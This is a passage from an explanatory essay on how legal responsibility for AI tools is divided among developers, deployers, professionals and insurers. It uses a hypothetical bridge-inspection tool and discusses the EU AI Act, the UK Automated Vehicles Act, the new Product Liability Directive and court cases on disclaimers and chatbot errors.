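| Retake rejected photographs | Inspection team leader | An approved camera and spare time in the schedule | Head of inspections |
| Check photographs in use C | Two named engineers | Full-size images and the power to order an inspection | Engineers from a neighbouring authority |
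| Stop the tool | Duty engineer | A switch that works without the developer's help | Named deputy |
| Report missed cracks to the developer | Head of inspections | Site results matched to the tool's readings | Named deputy |
| Warn every customer about a fault | Developer's safety manager | A list of the version each customer runs | Developer's chief engineer |

To find duties missing from the table, the parties can follow a photograph from the camera to the decision about the bridge, then follow a fault from its discovery to its repair. Each party should then fill in the "holder" column without seeing the other's answers. If they disagree about 4 of 30 duties, those 4 are the ones that both parties or neither would have carried out.

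A gap of this kind contributed to the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a connection. The structural engineers expected the fabricator to design that connection, but the fabricator thought it had already been designed by the engineers. The engineers' firm had nevertheless stamped the fabricator's drawings, and two of its engineers later lost their Missouri licences.

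### When a deployer becomes the provider

The parties can't assign every duty as they like. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer can become a system's provider, the Act's term for its developer, and take on the obligations that come with that role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists three ways this can happen. The deployer:

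1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Only the first of the three rules allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. If the developer offered the bridge tool only for sorting archives, and the authority used it to decide whether bridges stay open, the authority would probably become the provider under the third rule. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and would have to keep the documents for ten years.

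The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This arrangement is sound because the new provider receives the information along with the duty.

The developer doesn't have to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Stating this limit therefore shifts responsibility to the deployer here, which a general warning would not do. A deployer that ignores the limit takes on all the obligations of a provider but has no right under this Article to the documents it needs to meet them. Few deployers could comply, so in practice the limit works as a ban. This is reasonable if the authority deploying the system read the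 limit, but hard on an authority that didn't notice it.

The exception is awkwardly drafted because it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original developer from the provider's role. Read literally, a developer that ruled out high-risk use might remain the provider. The exception goes on to mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so it was probably meant to remove only those. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

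For general-purpose tools, the division of duties depends largely on how the developer describes the tool. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the user of such a tool decides what it is for, and may therefore take on a provider's obligations by choosing a high-risk use. But under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a system already counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, so a deployer that puts it to a high-risk use has not changed its purpose.

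| How the developer presents the system | Who is the provider once a deployer puts it to a high-risk use | Must the original developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| For one low-risk purpose, with nothing about other uses | The deployer | Yes |
| With high-risk uses clearly and consistently excluded | The deployer | No |
| For almost anything, with no consistent limits | The original developer, under the draft guidelines | It already has the provider's obligations |

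Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The road authority, for example, would be responsible for its own photographs but not for those the developer used in training.

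### Automated driving in Britain

Britain has written a much more detailed division of duties into law for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control of an authorised vehicle while it drives itself. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes who would be responsible for what:

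| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, the company or person behind the vehicle | Ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally throughout its life |
| User-in-charge | Stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, hold a licence, and take over when the vehicle demands it |
| Licensed operator, for journeys without a user-in-charge | Detect and respond to problems such as breakdowns and emergencies |
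| Insurer | Compensate victims when the vehicle caused the crash while driving itself, then recover the money from others who are liable |

While the vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. If it jumps a red light, the person in the seat is not guilty. Responsibility returns in stages:

1. The vehicle issues a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set time.
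2. During this transition period, the user-in-charge remains immune and the vehicle has to keep driving safely.
3. When the period ends, the user-in-charge becomes responsible, even if they haven't taken over.

The Act makes two exceptions to the last stage. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity if the offence happens because the vehicle did not respond safely when nobody took over. They also keep it if the vehicle hands back control when a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the offence, such as a moment before the vehicle runs a red light at speed.

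The user-in-charge remains responsible for some things they can see or control. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user-in-charge has walked away from the vehicle. It also doesn't protect someone who deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the vehicle drives itself where it isn't authorised to. A user-in-charge also commits an offence by setting off in a vehicle that is obviously in a dangerous state.

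The division works partly because a vehicle can't be authorised as self-driving if someone has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. A manufacturer therefore can't get authorisation and then shift responsibility back to the driver with a notice saying to stay alert at all times.

The handover is harder to get right. The Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. The user-in-charge may have been watching a film on the built-in screen, and the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on how safely people can resume driving. A legal duty to take over doesn't mean that people can. The trained pilots of Air France Flight 447 failed to recover when their autopilot disconnected.

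Claiming the immunity is also difficult because a defendant has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. Only the vehicle's records are likely to show this to the second. Drivers who face prosecution therefore need records of when the system starts and stops driving, when it issues a transition demand and when it detects a collision. The Law Commissions, which advised the government on the law, recommended recording these events, but they did so to help insurers settle claims.

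Under the Act, if the government suspends a vehicle's authorisation and the person using it could not reasonably have known, that person keeps their immunity. A road authority could ask for similar protection in its contract, for any period when the developer had narrowed the bridge tool's stated limits without telling the authority.

### Where implementation stands

Nobody has this immunity yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles. There can be no user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle, so a driver who reads e-mails while the car steers itself can still face prosecution.

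The government consulted on a safety standard from June to September 2026. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving vehicles be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The handover is the hardest part of dividing duties, and it remains one of the least settled because the document leaves it to other rules and defers the authorisation process to a later consultation.

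Permits for passenger services have come first. Lightwood announced the regulations on 23 April (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026), and most of the relevant part of the Act took effect on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). By October, companies were testing vehicles in London and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

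The committee's inquiry shows how easily a table of duties can omit something. A taxi driver also helps disabled passengers into the car, makes way for fire engines and calls for help if a passenger collapses. The committee heard that dealings with emergency services were disjointed and that there was no convincing plan for passengers who are assaulted or have a medical emergency. The vehicles on trial were also not wheelchair accessible. An organisation that replaces a person with a system should therefore list everything that person did, including tasks missing from the job description.

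The committee also objects to how the law divides authority. The government issues the permits, and Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis, can only give or refuse consent. The committee wants the power to issue permits transferred to Transport for London, which knows more about the streets. Until then, Transport for London can set conditions only when it gives consent. In October it had still not said when it would publish its guidance.

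### Professional sign-off

Professions assign responsibility to a named person. In the US, a licensed engineer who seals a set of plans confirms having been in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning the engineer directly controlled and personally supervised it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control.

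The society's ethics board applied this to AI in a 2024 case. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software and checked its plans only superficially before sealing them. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The board accepted the use of the software but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

An engineer can't supervise a neural network by questioning it about each step of a calculation, as they could a junior colleague. Responsible charge of AI-assisted work therefore requires the engineer to check the result, for example by recalculating a load or visiting a bridge, and an engineer who can't check it shouldn't sign off on the work.

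Lawyers have a similar duty to the courts. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says they must review AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before filing it. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every contract. The opinion is advisory, but courts can punish lawyers under the courts' own rules.

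Courts have done so repeatedly:

- In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed invented cases from ChatGPT and at first stood by them.
- In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT to find the citations.
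- In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

It is fair to make lawyers responsible for citations, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in minutes. Under the opinion, they also have a duty to notice when the AI has left out a decision that binds the court. That is much harder, for the same reason that a "no crack" reading is harder to check than a marked crack. The duty is still sensible for a trained lawyer, but lawyers can't fulfil it by glancing at the AI's list of cases.

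### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, this person protects the system and the company behind it. In a 2019 article, Elish discusses Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators thought a valve had closed when it was stuck open. A light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

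Blame is more mixed in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. In March 2018, an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez had control of the brakes and deserved some blame, but could not have changed Uber's decision to cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Nor could Vasquez have changed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against inattention, which federal investigators criticised.

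Clinicians make a similar complaint. Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and colleagues argued in 2024 that doctors risk becoming "liability sinks". In their scenario, a hospital introduces software that recommends treatments, and the doctor only checks quickly that each recommendation looks sensible. If a recommendation harms a patient, the doctor is still responsible, despite not having understood or controlled how the software reached it. US rules can add to the problem by exempting some software from device regulation because a clinician is supposed to be able to review it.

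A deployer can check for this problem by asking whether the reviewer had enough evidence and time to catch each of the tool's last ten serious errors. If the reviewer couldn't have caught eight of them, the duty to catch such errors belongs with someone else. For example, an engineer who receives 960 photographs a day can't examine them all properly, but the manager who sends them can send fewer.

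### Must someone hold the final decision?

The usual reply to these complaints is that someone has to make the final decision. A patient needs to be able to ask a person why the hospital chose a treatment, and that person must be able to change it. If nobody is responsible for the decision, the hospital can blame the software and the developer can cite its disclaimer.

Responsibility can also make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by automation bias. In an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots they would be accountable had no such effect, but pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

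Someone must make the decision, but that person need not be the last to see the output or bear the whole loss. In Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles, the company behind the vehicle is responsible for how it drives, and the insurer pays the victim first. Similarly, a hospital can leave the treatment decision with the doctor, cover the cost of claims itself, and make a named manager responsible for giving doctors enough time to review the tool's output.

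### What buyers can negotiate

A buyer can change much of this in the contract. The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and most of its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. In 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for buying AI, but they leave out liability, so buyers have to negotiate that themselves.

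An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. AI companies often offer business customers one against copyright claims, but that doesn't help a customer who acts on a wrong output. Contracts also tend to cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees. If the authority pays $100,000 a year and a false alarm wastes $2 million on a repair, a cap at that level leaves it with $1.9 million of the loss. (The figures in these examples are illustrative.)

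A developer that honestly states a 5% miss rate is unlikely to agree to pay for every missed crack, but the contract could make it pay when the tool performs much worse than stated. Suppose inspectors confirm 200 serious cracks a year, so the authority expects the tool to miss 10. If the developer must pay in any year with 17 or more misses, it will pay by chance in about 2% of years when the stated rate is correct, and in about 80% of years if the true rate is double that. The clause should count only photographs within the tool's stated limits, because the authority is responsible for any others.

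An indemnity is worth only what the developer can pay. If a single fault cost 300 authorities $2 million each, their claims would total $600 million, which could bankrupt a small software company. The buyer should therefore ask to see the developer's insurance policy and check its exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts their policy forms.

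Monitoring data is easier to overlook than money. Under the AI Act, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but inspectors may not find a missed crack until their next visit, up to two years later. The authority should ask for at least three years of logs, including the software version behind each reading, and the right to keep its own copy. It also needs to hear about faults that other customers report. In return, the developer can reasonably ask for the authority's site results, because it needs them to measure the miss rate.

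Finally, the buyer can ask the developer to delete disclaimers that contradict what the developer is selling. Denying all liability for decisions based on the output makes little sense in a contract for a tool that helps engineers choose repairs. The tool's stated limits should stay, and the developer should guarantee them by attaching them to the contract. Otherwise, a clause saying that the contract is the entire agreement may exclude the manual and the brochure.

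A single road authority may have too little bargaining power to obtain any of this, but a group of 50 buying together might. If the developer still refuses, the authority can limit the tool to uses where it can afford the loss. With a $100,000 cap and no guaranteed error rates, it could use the tool to sort its archive, but would be unwise to order repairs based on the tool's readings alone.

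## What courts and liability law make of disclaimers

The developer and the road authority can divide a loss between themselves by contract, but a driver injured on the bridge never signed that contract. If a wrong reading leads to a lawsuit, a disclaimer may matter in three ways:

1. It may prevent a duty from arising. Someone who gives advice but refuses responsibility for it may owe nobody a duty to take care over it.
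2. It may exclude or limit the damages for breaking a duty that does exist.
3. It may show that the user knew about the risk. A court may then decide that it was unreasonable to rely on the output, or that the user shares the fault.

A denial of liability aims for the first two effects, while a warning about errors can achieve only the third.

### Advice given "without responsibility"

In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency had placed orders for a client and was itself liable for the cost. The agency's bankers asked the client's bank about the client's finances. That bank gave favourable references "without responsibility", according to isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, a summary for surveyors. The client then failed, and the agency lost a substantial sum.

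The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a careless statement could make someone liable for a purely financial loss. But the bank won because it had refused responsibility from the start. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out that the inquirers had asked for the reference on the basis that the bank would not be responsible for it. Both sides were businesses, and the agency could have demanded payment in advance instead of relying on a reference given without responsibility.

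An adviser may not need a disclaimer to avoid liability to strangers who lose money. A bank carelessly vouched for a gambler who wanted to cash cheques for up to £800,000 at London's Playboy Club. The club had requested the reference through another company without being named, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that the bank owed it no duty. A haulage firm that loses income because the bridge tool's false alarm closes a bridge would probably also struggle to sue the developer, with or without a disclaimer in the manual.

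### The surveyor and the chimney

In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a disclaimer failed to protect a firm of valuers from liability. In 1980, a building society had the firm inspect a modest house that a customer was buying for £18,000. The valuers failed to discover that somebody had removed the chimney breasts and left the chimneys above them unsupported. According to isurv's *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the buyer saw a copy of their report and went ahead with the purchase. The chimneys later collapsed.

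The valuers had disclaimed liability, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 limits such notices. Under section 2(2), nobody can exclude liability for negligence unless the term or notice "satisfies the requirement of reasonableness", as a government answer in Hansard (1987) put it. In a linked case, the Court of Appeal had reasoned that the disclaimer stopped any duty from arising, so there was no liability for the Act to cover. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* reports that the Lords rejected this reasoning because it would have defeated the Act. A UK developer therefore can't avoid the reasonableness test by writing "we accept no responsibility" instead of "we exclude liability".

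To decide what was reasonable, Lord Griffiths asked four questions:

- Did the two sides have equal bargaining power?
- Could the buyer realistically have obtained advice elsewhere, given the cost and time?
- How difficult was the task?
- Who could better bear the loss, including through insurance?

All four counted against the valuers. Someone buying a cheap house could hardly afford a second survey, checking the chimneys was routine work, and the valuers could insure against mistakes. Lord Griffiths left open whether a disclaimer might be reasonable for industrial property or a very expensive house. Estates Gazette notes in a report on a later valuation case that the person relying on the disclaimer must prove it is reasonable.

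Suppose the bridge tool's developer also sells a $30 app that analyzes photographs of cracks in house walls. A homeowner who relies on it is in much the same position as the buyer in *Smith*. A road authority that employs engineers and negotiated its contract is closer to the agency in *Hedley Byrne*.

### Death and personal injury

Under section 2(1) of the 1977 Act, a business can't use a contract or notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, however reasonable the exclusion is. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies the same ban to dealings with consumers, while the 1977 Act still applies between businesses.

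In the UK, the developer might therefore be able to exclude liability for a wasted $2 million repair, but no disclaimer could protect it if its negligence killed a driver. The driver's family would still have to prove that the developer owed the driver a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the death. A missed crack doesn't prove carelessness, since even a well-built tool misses some cracks.

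The US has no single rule. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, similarly distinguishes between kinds of harm. A term that limits damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, but a limit on commercial losses is not. For services, the rule varies by state and activity. Many courts enforce waivers for risky pastimes such as skiing, but in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) California's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital make patients give up negligence claims as a condition of admission.

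### A false accusation by ChatGPT

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host. In 2023, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money.

On 19 May 2025, a Georgia state judge dismissed the case before trial, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that chatbots invent things, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and suspected that this claim was wrong, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and that the suit was more recent than its training data. The disclaimers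 were not the only reason OpenAI won. The judge also found neither negligence nor actual malice by the company, the ABA Journal reports.

Walters had not agreed to OpenAI's terms for this query, so the disclaimers did not bind him as a contract. They mattered because defamation depends on what the reader understands. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), stresses Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. OpenAI would have had a much harder case to defend if a reader had seen the same disclaimers but believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with Walters because of it.

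Google faces a similar claim from the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. On 24 July 2026, a court refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the claim continue but does not make Google liable.

Courts may also have to decide what legal effect disclaimers have when a chatbot's advice leads to physical harm. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice delayed care, which led to a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Unlike Riehl, the pastor claims to have acted on the advice.

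### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada lost a small claim over its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt booked flights on the airline's website. The chatbot gave the impression that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused.

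The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

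The tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada didn't decide whether companies can disclaim a chatbot's mistakes, though the case is sometimes taken to show that they can't. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but didn't provide them, so the tribunal had no disclaimer to assess. As a small-claims decision in British Columbia, the ruling also doesn't bind other courts. It does show that a link to the right answer may not protect a company whose chatbot confidently gives the wrong one. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and a well-drafted contract term is most likely to protect a company against claims for that kind of loss.

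### Tesla's warnings to drivers

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the people harmed had never seen the warnings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

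Tesla had told drivers to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel, but in August 2025 a federal jury found it 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and put the rest of the fault on the driver, McGee. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's warnings may have reduced its share of the fault, but they didn't eliminate it.

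The plaintiffs had two good replies to the warnings. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to certain kinds of highway, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Jurors also heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which made it sound more capable than the manual did. Tesla later argued that the references to Musk's claims were unfair, but Judge Beth Bloom disagreed (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

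Tesla has appealed, so the verdict may not stand. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse it or cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, opposes what it sees as a new duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry.

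### When a safer design was possible

The Chamber's objection concerns an important principle in US product liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements. The 1965 Restatement let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning. Under the stricter 1998 version, a warning that leaves much of a danger in place isn't enough if the manufacturer could reasonably have designed that danger out of the product. Many states, though not all, follow this approach.

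In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), the manufacturer lost even though its warning was specific, prominent and correct. A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel rim, although a label on the tyre warned against this and pictured a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding of a defective design because a safer tyre was available that would have made the explosion much less likely.

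Suppose the bridge tool's developer warns that the tool misses 15% of serious cracks in shadow, and a driver dies because the tool missed one. The driver's family could argue that the tool should have declined shaded photographs, a change that would have cost little. The warning would help them prove that the developer knew about the problem, which is a reason to build the limit into the software. A developer that conceals a known weakness also risks a claim for failing to warn.

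The Chamber's concern about hindsight is reasonable, because after a crash a jury can nearly always think of one more feature that would have prevented it. But the principle requires only a reasonable alternative, so a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the feature would have been too expensive or would have created other dangers. If following industry practice were always a sufficient defense, a whole industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same cheap safeguard.

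US courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so it's less clear how far the principle applies to AI software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislation will soon settle part of this question. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction published in May changed the date from 9 December.) Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

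An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under Article 15, the manufacturer can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person by contract. The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
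- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally.

It also covers financial losses that result from such harm, such as wages lost after an injury. It doesn't cover money lost without it, and only natural persons can claim, not companies or public bodies. A disclaimer therefore keeps much more of its force for costly decisions than for dangerous ones:

| Harm from a wrong reading | Claim under the new directive? | Can a disclaimer help the developer? |
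|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver | Yes, if the tool is defective | Not against this claim |
| Damage to the driver's family car | Yes, if the tool is defective | Not against this claim |
| Damage to a lorry used only for work | No | Possibly, under national law |
| $2 million wasted on sound concrete | No | Yes, if national law and the contract allow it |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses caused by an AI agent. The directive would not change that, because it would make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money.

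### Stated limits and defects

Stated limits still help determine whether a product is defective under the directive. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A clear statement that the bridge tool does not work on steel lowers what an engineer is entitled to expect from it. The statement protects the developer less if the developer could foresee that engineers would use the tool on steel anyway.

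The engineer's mistakes don't reduce the developer's liability to the driver either. Suppose an injured driver loses $1 million, and a court finds the developer 30% to blame and an engineer who skipped a required check 70% to blame. Under Article 13, if the tool was defective, the developer can still owe the driver the full $1 million, and may then recover some of it from the road authority under national law. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the jury's split of the blame determined how much compensation Tesla had to pay. A court applying the directive can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by driving past a barrier.

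The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer doesn't. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions, so test results and logs will often be more useful to it than a disclaimer.

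A defendant may be able to avoid liability under the directive by arguing that a wrong output is only information. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, information is not a product, and liability doesn't extend to the content of media files or e-books (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar rule to an Austrian newspaper that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's advice on a rash looks similar. But the recitals also treat AI developers as manufacturers, and a tool that checks photographs for cracks fails at its main function when it misses one. Courts will have to decide which wrong outputs are only information and which make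 the tool a defective product.

### National laws and the abandoned AI directive

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. When Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) of Reed Smith reviewed all 27 countries in September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Northern Ireland must also apply the directive (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

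Delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in a country without the new law would have to rely on the old national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new laws will also differ somewhat. Finland won't allow manufacturers to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which may make the test easier for claimants to meet. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive permits that change.

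The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act lets authorities penalise companies, but it doesn't compensate the injured person. The stronger argument against new rules is that the Product Liability Directive already covers most physical harm. Neither law does much for a business that loses money because of a wrong output.

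### What makes a disclaimer hold

The legal effect of a disclaimer depends mostly on the kind of harm. In the UK and the EU, a disclaimer can't exclude the main claims for physical injury, however it is worded, so a developer's effort is better spent on making the tool safer. For financial losses, the outcome depends more on what the disclaimer says and who reads it.

A specific disclaimer is better evidence than a general one that the user knew about the risk. Riehl had seen general warnings, but ChatGPT had also stated that it couldn't open the document he wanted it to summarise, which gave him a reason to distrust that particular summary.

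The user must also have a fair chance to see the disclaimer. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce licence terms that people could find only by scrolling down past the download button. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a written disclaimer of the warranty of merchantability (the promise that goods are fit for ordinary use) must be conspicuous. A disclaimer on page 40 of the bridge tool's manual is therefore weaker than the same disclaimer beside the reading.

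Marketing can undermine an otherwise clear disclaimer. In *Benavides*, Musk's claims gave jurors a reason to discount the manual. A company that promotes a chatbot for office work but calls it entertainment in its terms could face the same argument.

An experienced user with time to check has less excuse for ignoring a disclaimer. In *McCullagh v Lane Fox* (1996), an English appeal reported by Estates Gazette, an estate agent greatly overstated the size of a house's plot. The disclaimer protected the firm, partly because the buyer was experienced, was spending a large sum and could have had the plot measured. The buyer in *Smith* had much less money and no practical way to check the chimneys.

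The developer could write this disclaimer for use B, ordering a repair: "About half of the tool's 'crack' readings are false alarms. We are not liable for the cost of repairs ordered without a site visit." (The error rate is illustrative.) A road authority would struggle to argue that this disclaimer is unreasonable if it appeared in the contract and beside each reading, and the sales brochure was consistent with it. The authority employs engineers, knows how often the tool is wrong, and can avoid the loss by spending $5,000 on a visit.
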